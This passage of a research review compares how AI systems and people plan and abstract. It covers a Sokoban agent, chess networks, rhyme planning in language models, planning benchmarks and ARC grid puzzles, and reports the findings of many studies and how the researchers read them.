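The network's method resembles human planning in some ways. Ma and his co-authors found people reasoning backwards from goals, and the network extends routes backwards from targets. Both abandon unpromising branches, and both seem to do much of their work early in a puzzle. But the resemblance is weaker in the details. Huys's subjects dropped a sequence when they met a large loss, even if it led to something better, whereas the network drops a route when it meets an obstacle. The network also extends routes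 for several boxes at once, all over the board, while the model that best describes human play at four in a row explores one continuation after another.

The difference in depth between the agent's fifty steps and the four to six moves of practised human players is harder to interpret, because a step in Sokoban may be no more than walking one square, and no opponent interferes. Jarušek and Pelánek counted only pushes as moves, and by that count the agent's plans would be shorter. People can also think of "take this box to that corner" as a single subgoal, which may cover a dozen steps.

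People and the agent differ most clearly after a mistake that makes the puzzle unsolvable. Jarušek and Pelánek's players generally recognised the mistake and started again. The agent cannot restart, and it walks in circles until time runs out.

At the level of kernels and channels, the agent is very unlikely to be strongly equivalent to a person. A looser description, such as "work from both ends and drop what fails", might fit both. Whether the agent is weakly equivalent to people is unknown, because none of these studies compared the two on the same puzzles. Jarušek and Pelánek's puzzles also had four boxes, so researchers could check whether the agent fails or needs extra time on the ones that took people an hour. The comparison would still be lopsided, because researchers have read the agent's procedure partly from its weights but can only infer the human one from behaviour.

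The account of the agent is also incomplete, since Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. The agent sometimes saves walking by pushing one box part of the way, moving another, and then returning to the first, but the researchers do not know how it decides when to switch. Moving an obstacle or the agent's starting position by one square can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. In one simple puzzle, the agent endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same target.

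The findings may also depend on this design, whose layers match the board square by square. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a different network that keeps no memory between moves. Probes could decode its future pushes about as well as those of the network with memory, but it had to plan from scratch at every step, so waiting did not improve its play. It solved 59% of medium-difficulty puzzles, compared with 77% for the network with memory.

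## Planning in chess networks and language models

The Sokoban agent had no search program, but it learned to compare routes inside its network. Chess is a harder test of how well a system can plan this way, because the best chess programs still search and the best human players are very good. Language models raise a similar question because they produce one token at a time but often write text that seems to need planning.

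### Chess without search during play

Most strong chess programs choose a move by examining many possible continuations. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, instead trained a transformer to estimate the chance of winning after a given legal move in a given position. It makes this estimate for every legal move, usually about 30, and plays the move with the highest estimate. Because it compares single moves rather than sequences of moves, it does not search in the sense used here, unless it does so within a forward pass.

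The researchers took 10 million games from Lichess, a website where people play chess. They used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, with a limit of 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 24 years.

The researchers needed an engine to train the transformer because the record of a game shows only which moves the players chose and who won. Stockfish can score all the moves, including those the players rejected, and because it searches, its scores reflect what is likely to happen later in the game. The transformer learned to predict these scores without searching. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which describes a rival network, calls this distilling a search-based algorithm. The transformer's strength still depends on the searches Stockfish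 ran to produce the training scores.

The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people on Lichess in blitz games, which give each player only a few minutes for the whole game. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in its training data, so it cannot have memorised most of the answers.

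It did less well against programs that search. The ratings below come from a tournament among programs, so they are not comparable with the 2895 rating. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) normally combines search with a neural network. Part of that network, called the policy network, suggests moves.

| Program | Search during play | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
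| Leela's policy network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the available points, so the programs that search have a large advantage.

Some of the transformer's failures arose because it evaluated each position without a record of earlier ones. It could not detect when a third repetition would make the game a draw. It also might begin one forced checkmate, switch to another and finish neither, because the training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. The researchers added a check for repetitions and used Stockfish to choose among the top moves when the game was nearly won, so the rating of 2895 partly reflects these additions. A chess master who looked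 at the transformer's games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which chess programs may exploit more severely than people do.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

A network without a search program may still look ahead within a forward pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using Leela's policy network without its search program. The network is a transformer that processes the 64 squares much as a language model processes tokens, so researchers can examine its activity one square at a time.

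In one of their puzzles, White must move a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A player who did not foresee the rook move would have no reason to give up the knight. To test whether the network represents the rook move in advance, the researchers also ran the network on a slightly altered board, chosen so that it would prefer a different first move. They then copied the activity for a single square from the second run into the first.

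Copying the activity for the square where the player's next piece would land, such as h4, had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, the average effect across 22,500 puzzles was equivalent to reducing the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, had an effect equivalent to a drop to only about 37%.

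Two further findings make it more likely that a square matters because of a future move. One attention head often passes information from the square of the later move to that of the first. When the researchers set this connection to zero, the right move became much less likely in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also identify where the player's next move would land 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

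Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not, so their results show only that the stronger network looks ahead in some difficult positions. They did not test whether it compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that it does. In puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, disrupting the follow-up to one often made the network favour the other. Cruz also found weak traces of the player's fourth move.

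Cruz could not tell whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. It counts as planning either way by the definition used here, because the network's representation of a future move affects its present choice.

Leela's network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer chose the right move but the final layer chose another. The network still looked ahead in these puzzles, but 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and it usually ended up with a quieter move. When the researchers reduced the weight it gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 more but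 fail 129 that it had previously solved.

Like the transformer trained on Stockfish's scores, Leela's network learned from search, by predicting which moves a search program would favour. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that program on the puzzles the network had got wrong, the program favoured the right move in 99.4% of them. They therefore attribute the errors to the network's preference for safe moves, which serves it well in ordinary positions.

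### How strong human players choose moves

Strong human players rely on both pattern recognition and calculation. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. Grandmasters did not look much further ahead than other strong players, but they focused on good moves sooner. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4, but the master's advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were placed randomly.

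Much of the difference between players remains when they have little time to calculate. Bruce Burns found in 2004 that results in blitz chess accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings. But calculation still helps. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst reported in 2003 that grandmasters blundered more often in fast games than in slow ones.

Leela's full program divides the work similarly, with the network suggesting promising moves and the search checking them. Unlike a grandmaster, the network alone cannot spend longer on a difficult position. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer matched grandmasters only in blitz, where people have little time to calculate. Its rating is therefore good evidence that a network can match expert intuition, but weaker evidence about whether it could match experts who have time to think.

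### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a couplet, it chooses the rhyme first and writes towards it, rather than looking for a rhyme only at the end. They had set out to show that the model did not plan its rhymes.

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced "rabbit" to activity at the line break, before the model began the second line. Units for the sound of "grab it" activated units for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" units also contributed to the choice of "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

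When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" units, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the unit for "green" from another poem, it wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green", though it did not rhyme. The change worked only when made at the line break.

The intervention affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, so the model was planning in the sense used here. There is less evidence that it was searching, because the researchers showed that it had two endings available but not that it compared the lines that would lead to them.

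Researchers found units in a language model that represented planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their method may have missed the units. In a separate test on 25 poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. This test measures how well the model can write towards a word it is given, not how often it chooses one in advance.

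### How far ahead language models plan

Researchers disagree about how common such planning is, partly because they set different standards for it. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used probes to predict features of a model's whole answer, such as its length, from the model's activity on the question alone, and took this as evidence of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) objects that a probe could also predict the future output of a model that only ever wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though writing that sequence requires no plan.

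Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word both leads it to write that word and affects the words before it. One of their simplest tests is whether a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word will be "accountant". Of the Qwen3 models they tested, which had up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably wrote "an" when it was needed, and the smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the units that represent the coming noun made the models less likely to write "an", so that representation was influencing the choice of article.

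The same models did little planning when they wrote couplets. Near the end of the second line, they retrieved the sound they had to match from the first line. When the researchers changed the representation of this sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words before the new rhyme did not lead up to it any better than the original words had.

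In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the line about the carrot to the small model Gemma 2 2B. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the units for "habit" had an effect only just before it wrote that word. When the model wrote computer programs, it planned in some places and improvised in others. In one program that sorted a list by the second item in each entry, it wrote a comma partly because it was going to need a "1" several tokens later. When the researchers suppressed the units for "1", it closed the bracket instead of writing the comma.

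*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Changing a model's activity at the end of the first line of a couplet altered both the rhyme in the second line and some of the words before it. The researchers also took second lines the models had written, removed the last word and asked for a new one without showing the first line. The models supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the other words in the second line must have made that rhyme more likely.

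Part of the disagreement may come from where researchers intervene. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Of the more than ten models they tested, with up to 70 billion parameters, only Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of cases. In the others, replacing the activity changed the rhyme only when it was done at the last word of the first line, even though probes could also detect the rhyme at the line break in the largest models. Changing the activity at that last word could simply change the sound the model later uses to choose a rhyme, which would not require a plan. Maar and colleagues' finding that the words before the rhyme also changed is therefore better evidence of planning than the change of rhyme.

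Models also seem to look further ahead in some tasks than in others. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that a model's activity before it started to answer mostly concerned the next few tokens when the text followed simple grammatical rules, but concerned tokens further ahead when the model had to find a path. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found that information about later items in a random sequence fell sharply with distance, but increased as the sequence grew.

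Larger models showed more signs of planning in both Hanna and Ameisen's study and Ma and Rui's. None of these studies examined the internals of a leading 2026 model, so they may underestimate how much today's best models plan within a forward pass.

### The case that language models cannot plan

Models can also write out their plans, but the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University have argued that language models cannot plan on their own. Some planning problems need vastly more computation than others, but a model takes the same time to produce each token however hard the problem is. The group concludes that the model must be retrieving something similar from its training data rather than reasoning from principles.

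This argument is strongest when a model has to answer at once, because a model that uses a chain of thought can write a longer one for a harder problem. But a fixed amount of computation can be enough for good heuristics. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer does the same amount of computation for each move it considers, and it reached grandmaster level in blitz. Maar and colleagues add that people also have a limited ability to plan, yet still plan what they are going to say.

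Kambhampati's group tested language models with PlanBench, a set of planning problems they introduced in 2022. In one type, Blocksworld, the model must give a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules but replaces the terms with unrelated words, so that "pick up" becomes "attack". The change would not affect a program that worked only from the rules. GPT-4 solved about 34% of the ordinary problems but only about 4% of the disguised ones. When the group gave 50 people an ordinary problem, 39 solved it.

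The drop suggests that GPT-4 relied on familiar wording, but it does not show that people plan differently. Irrelevant content also affected people's answers about coffee and stew, and people might struggle to plan with meaningless verbs too. In 2024, the group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but did much worse on problems that needed longer plans.

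### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple made a related case in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle in gradually larger sizes. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

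Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Telling them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help much.

Alex Lawsen replied that the tests were partly at fault. Some larger versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution, so models lost marks for not solving them. He also argued that listing every move for the largest Hanoi puzzles would exceed the models' output limits, and showed that models could write a short program that produces the moves.

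These objections do not explain all the failures. The models already had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, which requires 255 moves, well within their output limits. Later in 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues confirmed this difficulty in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, but also found that models could solve very large river-crossing puzzles once the unsolvable ones were removed.

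The collapse shows that the models could not reliably carry out a long procedure in writing, even when given its steps. This does not mean they were below human level. Apple's researchers did not compare them with people, and few people would write out 1,023 moves without a mistake.

### Language models against planning programs

Conventional planning programs set a higher standard than most people would. They take a formal description of the possible actions and search for a sequence that reaches the goal. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) compared nine language models with one such program, Fast Downward, on five kinds of problem, including stacking blocks and operating lifts. It concluded that the models were promising but still needed a conventional planner to be reliable.

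Newer language models have caught up with specialized planning programs. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) compared leading models with Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, on eight kinds of problem from that competition, ranging from puzzles to manufacturing. The models produced valid plans of up to several hundred steps. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive with the best planners even when random strings replaced all the meaningful names in the problems.

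This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models only retrieve familiar plans, because random strings don't indicate what an action does. A model might still recognise a familiar type of problem from the structure of its rules, as an expert human planner might. The study did not test people, but the best models probably outperform them on these tasks, since few people could produce a valid plan of several hundred steps for a disguised problem without help.

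A model that produces a valid plan may have tried several sequences of steps in its chain of thought and discarded those that failed, or it may have applied a general strategy for that kind of problem without comparing alternatives. The plan alone is not enough to tell which. Examining the model's internals to find out would take a lot of work. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand what their method revealed about a prompt of only a few dozen words.

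## Abstraction in grid puzzles

Abstraction means finding the general rule behind a few examples and applying it to new cases. For example, someone who reads "lamp river lamp" and "fork cloud fork" can complete "tree shoe" with "tree", because the third word repeats the first, a rule that works for any words.

A person could also recall "tree" from memory, but only if they had seen that sequence before. Interpolation means estimating an answer from known cases on either side of it, such as guessing a child's height at seven from her heights at six and eight. It does not help here because "tree" does not lie between "lamp" and "fork" on any useful scale. Analogy comes closer. It matches the parts of one case to the parts of another, so that "tree" takes the place of "lamp" and "shoe" the place of "river". A person can draw an analogy from a single example without forming a rule that covers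 further cases, though comparing examples is a common way to find the rule.

To measure abstraction, researchers therefore need problems that the solver has not seen before, each with a rule of its own.

### An ARC puzzle

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published a collection of grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the format. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has two attempts to produce the second one exactly. The rules involve only things that children usually grasp by age four, such as objects, simple shapes and small numbers.

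The puzzle below is a simplified version of one from ConceptARC, an easier collection in the same format. Language models usually receive the grids as digits, with one digit for each colour.

| | First grid | As digits | Second grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | blue, red, green | 1 2 3 | red (2) |
| Example 2 | magenta, green, blue | 6 3 1 | green (3) |
| Example 3 | yellow, yellow, blue, yellow, yellow | 4 4 1 4 4 | blue (1) |
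| Test | cyan, yellow, red | 8 4 2 | ? |

The intended rule is to copy the colour in the middle, so the answer is yellow. Another rule also fits all three examples. It takes the colours that appear least often and picks the one with the second-lowest digit, or the only one if there is just one. In the first example the digits are 1, 2 and 3, and the second lowest is 2, which is red. In the third, blue is the only colour that appears just once. In the test grid the digits are 2, 4 and 8, and the second lowest is 4, so this rule also gives yellow.

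The two rules can give different answers on other grids. If the row were red, blue, green (2 1 3), the middle colour would be blue, but the second-lowest digit would be 2, for red. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 stated essentially the second rule for the original puzzle, though it may look contrived, and got the right answer.

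A few examples always fit many rules, so a solver has to prefer some rules to others. ARC's designers expect solvers to prefer the simplest rule that uses basic human concepts, such as "middle". A rule about the numerical order of the digits can fit the examples, so it isn't strictly wrong, but it is unintended because the digits are only labels for colours.

### How people solve the puzzles

Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, recorded every step people took on 75 ARC puzzles, a set they call CogARC. They tested 40 people under supervision by video call and 220 online workers. Participants had up to three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether they were right. The supervised group solved 89.5% of the puzzles and the online workers 80.1%, but individual workers ranged from 14% to 100%. The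 online average is probably slightly too high because it leaves out 13 people, mainly those who solved ten puzzles or fewer. On a typical puzzle, about 74% of the online workers were right on their first attempt.

These puzzles call for deliberation more than intuition. The online workers typically spent about 25 seconds on a puzzle before changing any cells, and longer on harder puzzles. Puzzles with more complex rules were harder, but larger grids and extra colours made no clear difference. Once people started to fill in the answer, they took no more detours on hard puzzles than on easy ones, which suggests that the difficulty lay in finding the rule. Over the session, they began their answers sooner but became slightly less accurate, so practice on one rule evidently did little to help them with the next.

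Most people began by copying the test grid and then editing the copy. They changed mostly the same cells on easy puzzles and diverged on hard ones, but their mistakes were often identical. On a puzzle that involved completing a rotating pattern, 54 people gave the right answer on the first attempt and 71 gave one of three wrong ones. Some people cleared their work, started again and arrived at the same wrong answer. Ahn and colleagues attribute the identical mistakes to shared assumptions about how such patterns usually continue. The same assumptions let people learn from two or three examples. A model weakly equivalent to people would have to make these mistakes too.

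### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues tested three reasoning models from 2025 on ConceptARC, which has 480 test grids built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". They asked for the rule as well as the answer grid, because a grid alone does not show which rule the solver used. Each model had one attempt at each grid. The researchers compared the models' answers with grids and rules that online participants had produced for an earlier study by the same group, which is led by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

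The researchers then judged every stated rule by hand. They called a rule unintended if it fitted the examples but missed the concept, and incorrect if it did not fit them. The table covers only correct answers. The models received the grids as digits and could run Python code, while people saw pictures.

| | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
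| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 therefore matched people's score, but about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The size of this difference depends on the human rules that nobody could classify. If the researchers leave them out, 91% of people's rules were the intended ones. If every unclear rule had concealed an unintended one, people would have done no better than o3. That is unlikely, but the true gap could well be smaller than 20 points.

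People and models were also shown the puzzles in different forms. A person shown only rows of digits might notice patterns in the digits too, but nobody has tested this. But the models' rules differed from people's in more than their use of digits. People more often wrote about objects and shapes, while the models more often wrote about cells, rows and values. For instance, to decide whether something was inside a shape, Gemini checked whether neighbouring cells connected to the edge of the grid.

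The rule a model states may not be the rule it used. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had done an addition, it described carrying a 1, which it had not done. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the answer grid in more than 90% of cases, but different rules can produce the same grid, so a match doesn't show which one the model used. The strangeness of some stated rules is better evidence that the model used them, because a model that only imitated human explanations would be unlikely to explain a puzzle about the middle colour by sorting digits.

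The models also lost points by using unintended rules. Just over half of o3's wrong answers came with a rule that fitted all the examples but gave the wrong result on the test grid. The models' strengths and weaknesses differed from people's. On puzzles about counting, o3 scored 80% and people 61%, but on puzzles that required removing stray cells from a pattern, o3 scored 47% and people 89%. Across the 16 concepts, difficulty for the models did not correlate significantly with difficulty for people, so o3 was not weakly equivalent to people.

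The models also often changed their approach to the same puzzle. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times each, the models' rules fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

### Effort, tools and images

Without code, o3's score on digit grids rose from 68.3% to 77.1% when it was given more tokens to reason with. Across right and wrong answers, the share of intended rules hardly changed, from about 54% to 55%. The share of unintended rules rose from 21% to 28%, and the share of incorrect ones fell from 25% to 17%. More reasoning apparently helped o3 find some rule that fitted the examples, which was often sufficient for a correct answer.

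When the models saw pictures, as people had, their scores collapsed:

| | Digits | Digits, with code | Pictures | Pictures, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | 68.3% | 67.9% | 6.7% | 18.1% |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium effort | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, medium effort | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

Formatting errors explain some of the lower scores on digits. Claude's score rises from 60.2% to 72.5%, about the human level, if correct grids in the wrong format count. Formatting explains almost none of the failure on pictures, where the models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place. Code helped o3 because the model could measure the picture with image-processing software.

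When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the score understated how well the models grasped the rules. With code, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test grids but answered only 29.2% correctly, and Gemini stated it for 23.5% but answered only 5.8% correctly. The score had overstated their grasp when the puzzles were given as digits, so the format affected whether the models looked better or worse at abstraction than they were.

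### Large models and very small networks

The systems that solve ARC puzzles have little in common. A reasoning model writes out possible rules, checks them against the examples and revises them. The amount it writes varies widely. Chollet and colleagues report that on one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. Outside software can add more rounds of checking. One such program raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles released in 2025, from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

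*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduces the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters that writes no text. The network keeps a draft of the answer grid and a separate set of numbers as working memory. It updates the working memory several times, uses the result to revise the draft, and repeats the cycle up to 16 times. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, higher than some early-2025 language models with thousands of times as many parameters. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), networks of this type train only on the ARC competition's own puzzles.

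*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) presents CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters that trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It uses the principle of minimum description length, which says that the best description of data is the shortest. If a grid contains fifty blue squares with red outlines, "outline every blue square in red" is much shorter than a list of red cells. CompressARC starts with random values and adjusts them until it can reproduce the puzzle's grids from as little information as possible. A short description has to use the patterns the examples share, so the same network can also fill in the missing grid. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card.

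Both small networks score well below people. But CompressARC was never given another puzzle, so it cannot have memorized an answer or reused a rule from one, and any prior knowledge it had must have come from its design. At least some ARC puzzles can therefore be solved without the concepts people learn in childhood or the large amounts of text used to train language models.

### Symbol-like mechanisms in a language model

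Many cognitive scientists have argued that abstraction requires symbols, internal placeholders that can stand for anything, like *x* in algebra. With symbols, "lamp river lamp" becomes A B A, and the rule no longer depends on the words. Nobody built such placeholders into language models, but *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta.

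The researchers gave the model two examples of either the ABA or the ABB pattern, made from random words, and the first two words of a third. It completed the pattern correctly 95% of the time. They traced its answers to attention heads that work in three stages:

1. In early layers, some heads compare the third word of each example with the two before it. They record which position it matches, and so whether it is an A or a B, largely without recording the word.
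2. In middle layers, other heads look back at these records and predict whether the next item should be an A or a B.
3. In late layers, a further group finds the word that plays that part in the unfinished example and raises its score.

For "tree shoe", the first two stages would yield "A", and the third would turn A into "tree".

To test the first stage, the researchers used pairs of examples such as "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". Both end in the same word, but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. When the researchers copied the activity at that word from one prompt to the other, the model's preference shifted towards the answer that the other pattern would give. Since the word was the same, the activity must have carried its role. Switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas the researchers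 had to switch off almost all of the least important heads to have the same effect.

The heads' activity also carries some information about the particular word, so the placeholders are not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why content affects the models' reasoning, as it affects people's when coffee turns into stew. They add that the human brain may also process symbols only approximately. Their evidence concerns a very simple rule. No one has traced in the same way how a model solves an ARC puzzle, which first requires determining what counts as an object.

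Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on the same patterns to investigate where such mechanisms come from. They swapped a network's internal record of A for that of B and measured how often it switched to the other pattern's answer. Networks trained on 200 examples almost never switched, while those trained on 100,000 always did. Varied data mattered more than network design, since even a plain network without attention developed the mechanism. These small networks reproduced only the first of Llama's three stages and applied the rule differently.

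One of their results shows that a high score doesn't reveal which method a network used. Networks trained with only 100 different words completed at least 95% of new sequences correctly, but swapping the records changed just 5% of their answers, so they were mostly using some other method. The researchers also trained networks on sequences in which each word always played the same role, then reversed the roles. Networks with the small vocabulary failed because they had learned which words were usually A and which were B, while those with a larger vocabulary had learned the rule and were unaffected.

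### Current scores and the contamination problem

According to ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 score the same on ARC-AGI-1 and about 94% on ARC-AGI-2.

Most individuals score lower. Estimates of the average online worker's score on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles range from 64%, cited by Beger and colleagues, to 77%, given in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026). On ARC-AGI-2 the average person scores 60%, although each puzzle was solved by at least two people. These studies did not all use the same puzzles, but the best models' lead over the average person is too large for that to matter much.

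Early in 2026, Vahdati and colleagues reviewed 82 approaches and found that scores typically fell by a factor of two or three between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They saw this as a fundamental weakness in combining several rules. The drop has almost disappeared in the best models, so the weakness was not fundamental to systems of this kind. It persists in some weaker models. Reflection's Beam 1.0, released in October 2026, scores 74.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

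It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from better abstraction. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while working on a grid of digits, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those digits, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's training data must have included a good deal of ARC material. The official test puzzles are not public, so the data need not have contained their answers, but the public puzzles are similar enough for training on them to help. The researchers could not tell whether developers had trained on ARC deliberately, or how much difference it made. This was one reason to develop ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with unfamiliar games.

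To measure roughly how much GPT-5.2 relied on the digits in the puzzles, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol such as "&" or "@", which leaves every intended rule intact. Over two runs, the model's accuracy fell from about 79% to 65% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. It evidently depended on the digits to some extent, either because it had practised with them or because it used rules about their order. But it still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles it had solved before, which practice with digits alone would not explain.

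### Using a rule in five ways

Someone who has understood a rule can usually do more with it than produce one grid. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether AI models can too, using ARC-AGI-1's 400 public training puzzles. For each puzzle, a model had to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five new pairs of input and output grids follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

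The five models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, produced the right answer grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five tasks for 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles the researchers made by hand, the models passed all five for 1% to 8%. Some drop is inevitable when a model has to succeed five times instead of once. A model with an independent 90% chance on each task would pass all five 59% of the time.

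The models' inconsistency is harder to dismiss. When a model had written a program that worked on the puzzle's own grids but then failed another task, its wrong answer usually contradicted the program, so it was usually not just applying one slightly mistaken rule throughout. However, the researchers set each task in a separate conversation, so the model had to find the rule again each time, whereas a person would remember it.

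The models were also poor at detecting human mistakes. On the new puzzles, they accepted between 47% and 71% of the wrong answers that the researchers' colleagues had given or designed, a much higher share than for most other kinds of faulty grid. This may be because misreadings that mislead people also mislead models, or because such errors are simply harder to detect.

The low scores do not show that the models are worse than people at these tasks. The researchers did not give the five tasks to ordinary people, many of whom could not write the program. For the new puzzles, they checked only that at least one colleague could produce the right grid. They also mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort, and the models were older than those that now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

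## Abstraction and planning in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Unlike grid puzzles, the games come without worked examples, and players don't know in advance what kind of answer to produce. They have to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning and plan how to get there.

In the game cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player wins by turning the container the right way before dipping it, so that the paint reproduces a pattern in the top left corner. Nobody tells the player any of this. Of the 11 people who tried the game, eight finished all six levels.

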